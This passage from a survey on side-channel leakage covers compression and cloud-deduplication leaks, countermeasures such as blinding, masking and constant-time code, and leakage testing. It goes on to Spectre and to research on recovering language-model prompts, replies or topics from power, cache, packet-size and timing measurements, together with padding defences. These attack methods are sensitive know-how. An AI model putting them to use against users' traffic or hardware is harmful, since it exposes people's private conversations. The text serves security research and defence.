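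That September, John Kelsey described the opposite effect. *Compression side channel* (Harris, 2001) quotes his basic result that lossless compression leaks information about its input through the size of its output. Many compressors replace a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier appearance. If an attacker can insert text into a message that also contains a secret, the compressed message is shorter when the inserted text resembles the secret.

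For example, suppose a message contains "code=7391" and the attacker can add a string to it. Adding "code=7" repeats six characters of the original and adding "code=4" repeats only five, so the first version may compress to a slightly shorter output. In the ideal case, the attacker needs at most 10 attempts for each digit, or 40 for the whole code, instead of up to 10,000. Real compressors round their output to whole bytes, which may hide a one-character difference.

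Kelsey tested a version of this on random PINs. He ranked the candidates by how well they fitted the observed lengths, and the right PIN was among his top 20 about 60–70% of the time. Twenty blind guesses at a four-digit PIN would succeed 0.2% of the time. He also described a simpler test for an attacker who suspects that a message contains a particular long string. The attacker adds the string to the message and checks whether the result compresses unusually well.

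Kelsey published a paper on leakage through compression in 2002, but the idea caused little trouble on the web until 2012. That year, Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong presented CRIME, which used TLS compression to recover login cookies. Browser makers responded by turning that compression off. This didn't stop BREACH, in 2013, which used the separate compression that web servers apply to the pages they send.

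Compressed length is measured leakage, but it can be almost free of noise because a network randomly delays messages without adding random bytes to them. Any noise in the length has to be added deliberately.

### Deduplication in cloud storage

Cloud storage companies look for repeated data across all their customers' files, so when thousands of people store the same film, the company needs to keep only one copy. *Secure Deduplication of Encrypted Data without Additional Independent Servers* (Liu, Asokan and Pinkas, 2015) cites estimates that a business can realistically expect this deduplication to cut its storage by 90–95%.

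The company can remove duplicates after customers have uploaded their files (server-side deduplication), which saves storage but not bandwidth. Client-side deduplication saves both. The program on the customer's computer first sends the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If the server already holds a file with that hash, the program skips the upload.

Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg recognised in *Side Channels in Cloud Services* (2010) that a skipped upload reveals something about other customers. To find out which services were affected, they uploaded a file from one account and then tried to upload it again from a second. Northwestern Polytechnical University's teaching slides *Introduction to Secure Deduplication v1.0* (2019) list Dropbox, MozyHome and Memopal as services that didn't transmit the file a second time.

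Suppose Alice suspects Bob of having a document that nobody else would own. She tries to upload a copy, and if the program skips the upload, somebody has already stored the document. This doesn't identify Bob, so she has to rely on her belief that nobody else would have it. In membership inference terms, Alice is testing whether the document is a member of the server's collection.

She can also use this to fill in a missing detail. *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a payroll record that Alice knows completely except for Bob's salary. If salaries run from 5,000 to 15,000 in steps of 1,000, there are only 11 possible records, and she can try uploading each one. Each attempt tests a single value, so she may need ten attempts, whereas questions that halved the range would need four. Testing one value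 at a time is useless against a long random password, but practical for a salary or a PIN in a standard form.

Harnik and his co-authors also described a covert channel, a hidden way of sending messages. Malicious software on Bob's computer saves one of two random files, depending on whether it needs to send a 0 or a 1. After Bob's next backup, Alice checks which of the two files the server already has.

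Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because Alice only has to measure the amount of her own traffic. If all customers encrypted their files with their own keys, the leak would stop, but identical files would look different and the server couldn't deduplicate them. Some systems derive the encryption key from the file, so identical files look the same once encrypted. The server can then deduplicate them, but the leak returns.

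### The random threshold

Alice can still detect another user's copy of a file if the server waits until it has received, say, ten copies before it starts skipping uploads. She can first find the threshold by using several accounts to upload a file of her own that nobody else has. She then uploads copies of the target file in the same way. If the skipping starts one copy early, somebody else must have uploaded that file.

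Harnik and his co-authors proposed that the server choose a secret threshold T for each file, with every whole number from 2 to d equally likely. The server accepts a full upload of each copy before number T, then skips the upload for copy T and all later ones. Customers can't see it remove the extra copies uploaded before then.

With d = 5, there are four possible thresholds:

| Threshold | First upload skipped if Bob has stored the file | First upload skipped if nobody has |
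| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Alice's 1st | Alice's 2nd |
| 3 | Alice's 2nd | Alice's 3rd |
| 4 | Alice's 3rd | Alice's 4th |
| 5 | Alice's 4th | Alice's 5th |

Alice can't see the threshold. If the server first skips her second, third or fourth upload, she learns nothing, because each result is equally likely whether or not Bob stored the file. She learns that somebody else has stored it if the server skips her first upload, and that nobody else has if the server doesn't skip any until her fifth.

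For any d, if one other person has stored a file, Alice's first upload reveals this with probability 1/(d − 1). If she accuses Bob only in that case, her true-positive rate is 1/(d − 1) and her false-positive rate is zero, so her advantage is also 1/(d − 1). The rule satisfies the inequality that defines differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/(d − 1) for the presence of a single copy.

Even with a small δ, a few people can be completely exposed. If d is 101 and Alice tests 1,000 documents that each belong to one person, she can expect to identify about ten of them with certainty. The protection also weakens as more people store the file, because with k copies already stored, the chance that the server skips Alice's first upload is k/(d − 1).

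Unlike Kocher, Alice can't repeat the same test and average the results. The server draws the threshold once and keeps it, and each upload she completes adds a copy of her own. Limiting uploads per account adds little protection because, as Liu and colleagues note, an attacker can use several identities.

This privacy increases the company's bandwidth use. The server receives T − 1 full copies of a file, or d/2 on average, before it skips an upload. With d = 101, a very popular file crosses the network about 50 times instead of once. If only two people own a file, the server skips the second upload just 1% of the time, so rare files lose almost all of the bandwidth saving but keep the storage saving.

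Zuo and colleagues call the bandwidth overhead huge, but it depends on which files account for the duplicates. A file with 10,000 owners would cross the network at most 100 times, and Liu and colleagues found that popular files provide most of the benefit of deduplication. The overhead is worst for a service whose duplicates are mostly files with few owners.

Zuo and colleagues proposed a method for services that compare chunks of about 8 kilobytes instead of whole files. In the payroll example, the correct version requires no upload and each wrong version requires one chunk. A fixed minimum upload would not hide this difference, because Alice can add enough new random data to every version to exceed it. If the minimum is one chunk, she adds one chunk to each version, and then the correct one takes one chunk and the others take two. Their scheme therefore sends a random number of unnecessary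 chunks, which obscures the difference and uses much less bandwidth than re-sending whole files.

Client-side deduplication saves bandwidth only when a customer's program skips uploading a file the server already has, and the customer can see when that happens. Nobody has found a way to keep all the savings and reveal nothing. *Side channels in deduplication* (Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues, 2017) defined the security of deduplication schemes by the attacker's advantage and proved a bound on the trade-off between security and efficiency.

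## 1996 to 2026: how cryptographers reduce leakage and test for it

Cryptographers can reduce leakage by changing how a computer does a calculation, as long as the answer stays the same. This makes their task easier than that of a storage company, which has to give up some of its savings to hide its duplicates. Cryptographers can mix random numbers into the calculation so that an attacker can't predict its steps, or make the computer do the same work whatever the key is. Both methods slow the computer down and rely on assumptions about the machine that may stop being true when somebody updates it.

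### Blinding and masking

Multiplying an RSA ciphertext also multiplies the message inside it. Bleichenbacher used this property to attack SSL, but a device can use it for protection. To decrypt c, the device picks a secret random number r, multiplies c by r^e, and decrypts the product with its secret exponent d. The result is the message m multiplied by r, so the device divides by r at the end:

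(c × r^e)^d = m × r mod n

For example, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 encrypts to 31, because 4³ is 64 and 64 mod 33 is 31. If r is 2, the device multiplies 31 by 2³, which gives 17 mod 33. It decrypts 17 to get 8, then divides by 2 to get 4. If r is 5 the next time, the device decrypts 14 instead, gets 20, and divides by 5 to get 4 again. Kocher's attack requires calculating how long each step should take, and an attacker who sends 31 a thousand times can't do that because they never know which number the device is decrypting.

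Blinding adds little work because e is usually small. Makers of SSL software adopted it widely after Brumley and Boneh's attack in 2003. Blinding protects the device only if r stays secret and changes every time. It doesn't hide the sequence of operations, so someone who can tell squarings from multiplications in a single power trace can still read the exponent. The device can therefore vary the exponent too. In the example, 7, 27 and 47 all decrypt correctly, though a longer exponent takes longer to process.

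AES has no similar multiplication that a device can undo at the end, so designers protect it with masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. Suppose the secret byte is 103. The device picks a random byte, say 58, and XORs it with 103 to get 93. It then works on 58 and 93 separately and never handles 103. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any of the 256 values, whatever the secret is.

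The device can XOR the secret with a message byte by changing just one share. The table lookup in AES is much harder because looking up each share separately gives the wrong answer, so designers have to rebuild the lookup from operations that work on shares. Multiplying two secret bits takes four multiplications when each bit has two shares and nine when each has three, and the device needs fresh random numbers to combine the products safely. The amount of computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of shares.

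In return, the attacker's work grows much faster. Suppose the noise in a measurement is ten times the effect of one bit. Without masking, the number of measurements the attacker needs is proportional to 10², or 100. With two shares, the average at any single point in the trace doesn't depend on the secret, so the attacker has to multiply readings from two points. The noise in the product is about 100 times the effect, so the number of measurements becomes proportional to 10⁴. With three shares it is proportional to 10⁶.

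Masking needs noise to work, because an attacker who can read each share clearly can XOR the shares to recover the secret. The shares also have to leak separately. If the chip overwrites 58 with 93, it flips five bits, the number of 1s in the secret, 103, and its power use may reveal that number. Even well-designed masking only makes an attack harder. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, cite successful attacks on masked hardware that used up to 500 million traces.

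### Constant-time code

Suppose a server checks a secret code of 16 letters and digits, and stops at the first wrong character. The check takes longer when more characters at the start are right, so an attacker can find the code one character at a time. That takes at most 16 × 36 = 576 guesses, compared with about 8 trillion trillion for guessing the whole code at once. A constant-time check compares all 16 characters, records any difference, and decides only at the end.

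Constant-time code never uses a secret to choose which instructions to run or which memory address to read. The address matters because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so the time a lookup takes can reveal which part of a table the program has used before. In AES, the address of each table lookup depends on the key. A programmer can avoid this leak by reading all 256 entries every time and keeping one, or by calculating the value without a table. Programmers also have to avoid instructions that take longer for some numbers than for others, such as division on most processors.

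The running time can still depend on public information, such as the length of a message. But for any given length, the computer always does as much work as it would for the secret that takes the most work. This is practical for a cipher because the designer knows its steps in advance. AES with a 16-byte key, for example, always has ten rounds. A web server can't work this way, because one request may need a single lookup and the next a search through millions of records.

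### Random delay and predicted release times

Even when the amount of work has to vary, an operator can control when the result leaves the machine. Adding a random delay, the simplest method, only forces the attacker to take more measurements, as the averaging rule implies.

In Kocher's 1996 example, adding random delays that averaged several seconds per operation only raised the number of timings an attacker needed from 1,000 to 10 million. The attacker may need fewer, because the fastest replies are those that happened to get almost no delay, and comparing them can work better than comparing averages.

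Adding random delay does not remove the underlying difference in running time. Releasing every result after the same fixed time removes it completely, but that time has to be long enough for the slowest request, so if some requests take five minutes, every user has to wait five minutes.

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a compromise in which a separate program, the mitigator, sits between the service and the outside world and predicts when each result will be ready. If a result is early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time. If a result is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule. Operators can use this method on systems whose internal operations are not fixed, because the mitigator treats the service as a black box.

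In one version, each failure doubles the predicted time. Suppose the first prediction is one second:

| Request | Result ready after | Released after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 seconds | 1 second |
| 2 | 0.8 seconds | 1 second |
| 3 | 1.6 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 0.4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5 | 1.9 seconds | 2 seconds |

An observer learns that the third request was the first to take more than one second and that no request took more than two, but does not learn the exact times.

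The leakage is limited because the prediction can fail only a few times. If no request takes longer than 300 seconds, the prediction can double at most nine times, from 1 second to 512. Over M requests, each doubling can happen at any of the M requests or never, so an observer can see at most (M + 1)⁹ patterns. The base-2 logarithm of that number gives the limit in bits, which is about 150 for 100,000 requests. Another 100,000 requests would add only nine bits.

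Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to services that handle several types of request. If a slow type of request delayed all the others, the service would be unusable, but if each type had its own schedule, the leakage would grow with the number of types. They let each type fail l times at its own expense before its failures slow down the rest. With R types and a longest running time of T, their bound in bits is

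log₂(M + 1) × ((R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1)

With one type of request, the first term in the larger bracket disappears, and what remains is close to the count of doublings above.

They tested the method on a web page that needed 49 requests to load. Treating all requests to the same host as one type nearly tripled the loading time. When they also separated the requests by kind of file, which gave seven types, the page took only about 30% longer to load, and the leakage bound was below 850 bits for 100,000 requests. Treating every address as its own type made the page no faster and weakened the bound.

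Those 850 bits are an upper bound, and the real leakage may be far smaller. But an AES key can be as short as 128 bits, so the bound alone doesn't rule out losing a whole key. The bound is even less reassuring when the secret is a single yes or no. If the third request in the table is slow only when Bob's record is in the database, one failed prediction reveals that the record is there. The predictions must also depend only on public information, or the schedule itself will leak. Despite these limits, the idea has lasted, and Sun and Xiao (2026) adapted it to language-model servers in *Isonomy*.

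### Testing for leakage

Cryptographers can sometimes prove a masking scheme secure under assumptions about what leaks, but a real machine may not satisfy those assumptions. Cock, Ge and colleagues thought formal analysis could not handle timing channels, even on seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness. They collected 2,000 hours of measurements instead.

In 2011 researchers from Cryptography Research, Kocher's company, proposed testing a device by looking for any sign that its measurements depend on the data, without trying to recover a key. The test doesn't require trying every known attack, which matters because new attacks keep appearing. The tester records one group of traces while the device repeatedly encrypts a fixed message, and another while it encrypts random messages under the same key. If the power use doesn't depend on the data, the two groups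 should have the same average at every point.

The tester compares the averages with Welch's t-test:

t = (average of A − average of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of traces in them. The formula divides the difference by the amount that chance would typically produce. By custom, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. If there is no leak, chance produces a value that extreme about once in 100,000 tests. The two groups of AES traces in Kocher's 2011 demonstration differed by roughly 15 on this scale.

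To see how many traces a test needs, suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the true difference is 0.1, and each group has n traces. Then t is 0.1 × √(n/2) on average. This average reaches 4.5 when n is 4,050, or 8,100 traces in total. Even then the tester finds the leak only about half the time, because t falls below its average as often as above it. Finding the leak 95% of the time takes about 15,100 traces in total.

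| True difference, as a share of the noise | Traces for a 50% chance of finding it | Traces for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 8,100 | 15,100 |
| 0.04 | 50,600 | 94,400 |
| 0.01 | 810,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.001 | 81 million | 151 million |

Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on three ordinary chips and exploited single-bit differences as small as 0.04 to 0.06. They argue that testers should also worry about differences of 0.001, because of the attacks on masked hardware.

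The tester runs a separate test at each point in a trace, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of points. The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for these tests, made this problem much worse by accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm at each point. A second set of traces had to confirm any leak, but Whitnall and Oswald calculated that a device with no leak would still fail more than half the time once the trace had 600 points. They concluded that almost every device would fail if laboratories followed the standard exactly. With the threshold of 4.5 and the same confirmation, false alarms stay rare even in traces with millions of points.

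The 2016 edition also required too few traces, with 10,000 for its third security level and 100,000 for its fourth and highest. Whitnall and Oswald found the smaller number inadequate even for chips that are easy to attack, and neither number was enough to detect a difference of 0.001.

A device that passes may therefore still have leaks that are too small for the test to detect, or of a kind that it can't detect. Comparing averages finds nothing in a well-masked device, although an attacker who combines several points in the trace may still recover the key. Testers can process the traces first to look for such combinations, but the 2016 standard didn't require it. The test also uses one fixed message and one key to represent all others. If the fixed message happens to make the device use an average amount of power at some point, the tester sees no difference there. A test of power use also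 doesn't measure leaks through timing, sound or heat.

The number of traces in a test is a poor guide to the number an attacker needs. A tester looks for any dependence on the data, while an attacker who knows what to look for can use a more sensitive method on fewer traces. If a device fails the test, that doesn't prove an attack is possible, because the leak may depend only on the message, or on values so deep inside the cipher that nobody can use them to find the key.

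ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) replaced the 2016 edition and updated its test methods. According to its new introduction, the tests can give only low to medium assurance, because the tester treats the device as a closed box, and attackers with more resources may still break a device that has passed. The 2024 edition is still current, but it refers to the 2012 and 2017 editions of two companion standards, which appeared in new editions in 2025, according to atsec's *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025*. Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2021) drafted rules for using such tests in the US government's approval programme for cryptographic products. NIST was still working on the rules in January 2025.

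Software developers can run a similar test on their own computers with dudect, a small program that Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede published in 2017. It times a piece of code on two kinds of input and compares the timings with Welch's t-test. The developer doesn't need a model of the processor, because the code runs on a real one. If dudect finds no difference, it reports only that the code may be constant-time, and more timings could still change the result.

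### When protection lapses

A test applies to one program on one machine. When the software or hardware changes, the result may no longer hold.

One cause is the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor and has to preserve the program's results but not its timing. If the code compares all 16 characters of a secret, the compiler could put back the early exit at the first mismatch, since the result would be the same. In 2024 Antoon Purnal of the company PQShield found a leak like this in the reference code for Kyber, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers. The programmers had avoided any branch that depended on the secret, but some versions of the Clang compiler created one that reading the source code would not have revealed.

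Processors can also leak secrets that the programmer took care to protect. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched may stay in the cache, where another program can detect it by timing. In January 2018, researchers announced the Spectre attacks, which exploit this behaviour to leak secrets through instructions that a program should never have run. Checking only the program's intended steps was therefore no longer enough.

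Processor and software makers have added protections since then, and researchers keep finding ways around them. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Branch Target Reuse, an attack that the research group VUSec disclosed in September 2026. It targets just-in-time compilers, which translate code while a program runs. Web browsers and operating systems use these compilers.

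Cloud services face a harder problem, because they run code from many customers on the same machine. Cloudflare Workers runs many customers' small programs in one operating-system process so that they start quickly. The programs can't read one another's memory directly, but one might use a Spectre attack to learn what another's memory contains. Cloudflare therefore limits programs' access to clocks. In an earlier post, Cloudflare acknowledged that an attacker could still strengthen the signal, repeat the attack many times and use statistics. Its own test attack leaked 120 bits an hour under ideal conditions.

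Giving every program its own process would be safer but slower. *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation* proposed a defence with less overhead, which detects suspicious programs and moves only those into separate processes. It wrongly flagged 0.61% of programs, and the paper concluded that the defence fully stopped leaks between customers.

That conclusion did not last. Cloudflare reassessed the risk in 2024 and 2025, and published an account of new attacks and defences in August 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that researchers leaked a login token on the live service at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate. At 12 bits a second, a 1,000-bit secret would leak in less than a minute and a half, instead of more than eight hours.

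The researchers controlled both the attacking program and the victim, and they placed the token in the victim's memory, so no customer lost data. They ran their measurements at night, when the servers were least busy. Heavier load slowed the attack but did not prevent it. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years.

The defence failed for two reasons. It moved a suspicious program only after a run had finished, so a program that kept running could keep leaking. The program's other activity could also weaken the warning signal until it fell below the threshold for action. Cloudflare regards these as flaws in how it built the detector, while the researchers see them as fundamental limits of this way of detecting attacks. The earlier evaluation partly supports the researchers' view, because it could test the detector only against known attacks. Cloudflare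 has improved the detector. It has also separated programs within the same process using barriers that don't depend on detecting an attacker first.

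## 2018 to 2026: what hardware and encrypted traffic reveal about a running model

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and runs on the same kinds of chip as a cipher. Researchers could therefore apply the methods Kocher used on smart cards to neural networks with few changes. The secret is usually either the network's design or the text or image a user has given it.

### Power and electromagnetic measurements

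Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, measured the power use of a programmable chip running an image-recognition network. They focused on the first layer, which works directly on the image and combines only a few neighbouring pixels at a time. An attacker can therefore recover the image piece by piece, much as differential power analysis recovers a key byte by byte. They reconstructed pictures of handwritten digits with a recognition accuracy of up to 89%. These measurements require connecting an oscilloscope to the chip's power supply or hiding a measuring circuit inside the chip, so they assumed the attacker worked for the chip's designer or the hosting company.

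In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered the structure of a neural network on a small microcontroller from its power use and electromagnetic emissions. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) describe that work in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* and report their own measurements of a Llama language model with about 1 billion parameters, running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

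A secret key stays the same over thousands of measurements, but a model usually writes a given reply only once, so the researchers collected repeated measurements in advance. They recorded 120,750 traces of the model writing 50 known words, most of them related to health. They trained a classifier on most of the traces, and it then identified the word in a single new trace 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

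The leak came from the last step of the computation, when the model multiplies 2,048 numbers that summarise the text so far by a table with a row for each of its 128,256 tokens. Welch's t-test gave values well beyond the usual threshold of 4.5, but classifiers using the raw traces were right only 5–7% of the time. The attack succeeded once the researchers converted each trace into an image of its frequencies over time, so a tester who tried only raw traces might have concluded that the device was safe.

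In a second attack, they estimated the 2,048 numbers and used them to rank every token in the vocabulary. For 25 words that were not in the training traces, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases but never in the top five. They also reconstructed users' prompts, and 88.7% of the reconstructions contained the right keyword. But every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, so the task was much easier than recovering a real prompt, such as a letter to a doctor.

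The attack needs a probe against the circuit board, next to the processor. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used an electronic trigger to mark the start of the computation. They think an attacker could manage without either aid, but they didn't test this or try the attack on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models.

An attacker who shares a GPU may not need a probe, because NVIDIA's GPUs report their power use and temperature to ordinary programs. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue that these readings defeat the partitions cloud companies use to divide a GPU among customers, because the sensors measure the whole chip. From two minutes of readings, taken about seven times a second, they identified the running model's family with an average accuracy above 89%. They also recovered design details such as the number of layers, but not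 users' text. NVIDIA told them that operators should turn the readings off for sensitive work.

### The processor's cache

A language model first looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per token. As in AES, the lookup address depends on the secret. Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, ran a second program on the same processor as the model. The two programs shared the memory that held the model's table, so the second could detect from the cache which rows the model had just used.

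The program could effectively watch only about 200 of the roughly 128,000 rows. If it watched more, the model's other data pushed rows out of the cache before the program could check them again. It recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text, and 80–90% of an API key, a long random password that one program uses to log in to another. Although the key's randomness makes it hard to guess, it was easier to recover than English text because random digits and letters break into a fairly small set of tokens, while English can use almost any of them.

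The model also looks up each token it writes, so its output leaks too. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a similar leak in models that people run on their own computers. That leak persists when a GPU does the rest of the computation. The output leaks in order because the model writes one token at a time. The model processes the prompt's tokens together, so an observer sees them out of order.

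The cryptographer's remedy is to hide which addresses the program reads. *OTRO* (2026) does this for the tokeniser, which also looks up private text in tables, but the tokeniser then runs 19.3 times slower. Tokenising normally takes about 7% of the time before the first token of the reply appears. If the rest stayed the same, users would wait about 2.3 times as long for that token.

### Token lengths in packet sizes

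An internet service provider, a government or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi can record a user's encrypted traffic, even though most outsiders can't attach a probe to a model provider's machines or run a program on them.

The encryption on modern web connections adds a fixed number of bytes to each message. If a service sends each token as soon as the model writes it, the packet sizes reveal the length of every token. For example, the tokens in the reply "Your deposit is protected" have 4, 8, 3 and 10 characters, including spaces. If each packet carries 100 bytes of overhead, an observer sees packets of 104, 108, 103 and 110 bytes.

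"Your partner is dangerous" produces the same sizes, but few sensible texts fit the whole pattern of a longer reply. In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into plausible text. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. In March 2024, Cloudflare began adding text of random length to each token it streamed.

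### Output length in total time

A service can hide the lengths of individual tokens by sending the whole reply at once, but an observer can still time the reply. A model takes roughly the same time to write each token, so the total time reveals roughly how many it wrote. At 20 milliseconds per token, for example, a reply that takes 1.2 seconds has about 60 tokens.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used response times and the sizes of encrypted replies to identify the language a user was translating into. Tokenisers split some languages into many more pieces than others, so the average token size varies by language. An observer can estimate this average by dividing the size of the encrypted reply by the number of tokens, which is itself estimated from the response time. Over a network, the attack identified the language with an average precision of 75.8–83.2% on three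 translation models. In the experiments, the attacker could observe up to 50 translations into the same language.

They also studied models that classify a text and explain their answer. Explanations tend to be longer for some answers than for others, so their length can reveal the answer. By timing OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet, they inferred the answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% when they knew the exact number of tokens. Both attacks require knowing what task the user has given the model.

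The total time was nearly useless for finding a 56-bit key, but it can be enough here because the secret is one of a dozen languages or a few answers.

### Speculative decoding

Many services use speculative decoding to save time. A small model or another fast method guesses the next few tokens. The main model checks all the guesses in one step and keeps those before the first mistake. This saves time because checking several tokens together takes little longer than generating one.

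Suppose the service guesses three tokens ahead. In a stock phrase, all three guesses may be right, and the main model adds one more token, so the user gets four at once. In the middle of an unusual surname, the first guess may be wrong, and the user gets only one. A sequence such as 4, 4, 1, 1, 2 therefore shows where the text was predictable. The division step in RSAREF leaked in a similar way.

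Carlini and Nasr demonstrated the leak in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. On open-source systems, they could learn the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or help with code, with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell specific messages apart or infer the user's language. An attacker who could also send their own input could recover phone or credit card numbers, but only on the open-source systems.

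*When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested whether an observer could tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the model's output was set to low randomness, accuracy was above 75% for all four versions of speculative decoding. At high randomness, it ranged from 24% to 99.6%. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) inferred private details in medical and financial applications with 71–92% accuracy on an open-source service and 50–90% on ChatGPT.

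This leak may depend on details that a provider can change without notice. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of ten topics a conversation was about from the number of tokens that arrived together. They were right 73.3% of the time for medical questions on DeepSeek's chatbot. Their accuracy on the GPT-4o API was only 11.0%, about the same as guessing. They suggest that OpenAI had either optimised its service further or deliberately rearranged its packets.

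Sending tokens at fixed intervals would remove the variation, but users would lose much of the speed that speculative decoding provides.

### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 models from major providers to see whether someone who records encrypted traffic could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces so that the provider could not reuse a stored answer. They then trained three kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart by the sizes and timing of the packets in the replies, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

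Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering. Raising one usually lowers the other, so the researchers scored each model by its average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50%.

The classifiers were nearly perfect for most models. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models scored above 98%, but their table shows only 12 above 98% and another five between 97% and 98%. Packet size was usually much more useful than timing. For Mistral Large, the best score was 100.0% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

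Somebody monitoring a whole network would find few conversations about money laundering, so the researchers also projected the precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations to every one on the topic. These are some of their results:

| Model | Score | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall | Tokens per packet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
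| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% | 4.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 55.3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.2 |

Seventeen models had a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall, and eight of them still had it at 50% recall. The test was too small to show that an eavesdropper could find half of all such conversations with no false positives.

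The other figures in the table are consistent with a test on about 2,300 unrelated conversations, so "100%" means that the classifier wrongly flagged none of them. Suppose a network carries a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. At 50% recall, the classifier finds 50 of the 100. If it had wrongly flagged just one conversation in the test, the same error rate would give about 430 false positives in the million and a precision of about 10%, which explains the 10.5% for Qwen.

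Even with no false positives in 2,300 attempts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.13% at 95% confidence. That rate would mean 1,300 false accusations and a precision of about 4%. To show that at least half of the accusations were correct, the test would have needed about 60,000 unrelated conversations without a false positive.

McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the projections are extrapolations and should be interpreted conservatively. They also expect real attackers to do better in some ways, because accuracy improved with more training data and an eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations. But they tested one topic, money laundering, against a random mixture of questions. Such a mixture contains few questions about tax evasion or bank regulation, which a classifier would be more likely to confuse with money laundering.

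### Padding, batching and extra packets

The researchers tested three defences. Padding adds text of random length to each packet, batching sends several tokens together, and injection adds fake packets at random moments. They measured padding on Microsoft's live service with it turned on and off, and simulated the other two on recorded traffic.

| Defence, tested on GPT-4o mini | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
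| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger packets |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger jumps |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The drops look small partly because the defences helped GPT-4o mini unusually little. For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. A small drop can also matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, but its projected precision at 20% recall was only 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or judged that random padding probably made the attack impractical with current methods.

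Averaging can reduce the effect of random padding. An eavesdropper sees each token only once, so they can't average out the padding on a single token, but they can average over a whole reply because its topic stays the same. If the padding has a standard deviation of 10 bytes, the average padding over 400 packets has a standard deviation of only half a byte. Random padding therefore hides individual words much better than it hides a general tendency towards long ones.

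Padding every token to the same length would remove the differences in size. On DeepSeek's API, Zhang and colleagues found about 264 bytes of fixed overhead per token. An average token has about 4.5 characters, so padding each one to 32 characters would enlarge the packets by only about 10%, though a few longer tokens would have to be split. The total number of tokens and their timing would still be visible. Hiding the total as well would require padding every reply to the maximum length allowed.

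McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some providers declined to act and others never replied. The scores for all 28 models predate these changes.

### Leaks beyond the provider's own service

A provider's padding protects only the traffic that the provider sends. Many companies build chatbots on another provider's model. Their servers receive the padded tokens, remove the padding and pass the tokens on to users, often one at a time. An eavesdropper near a user then sees the original token lengths.

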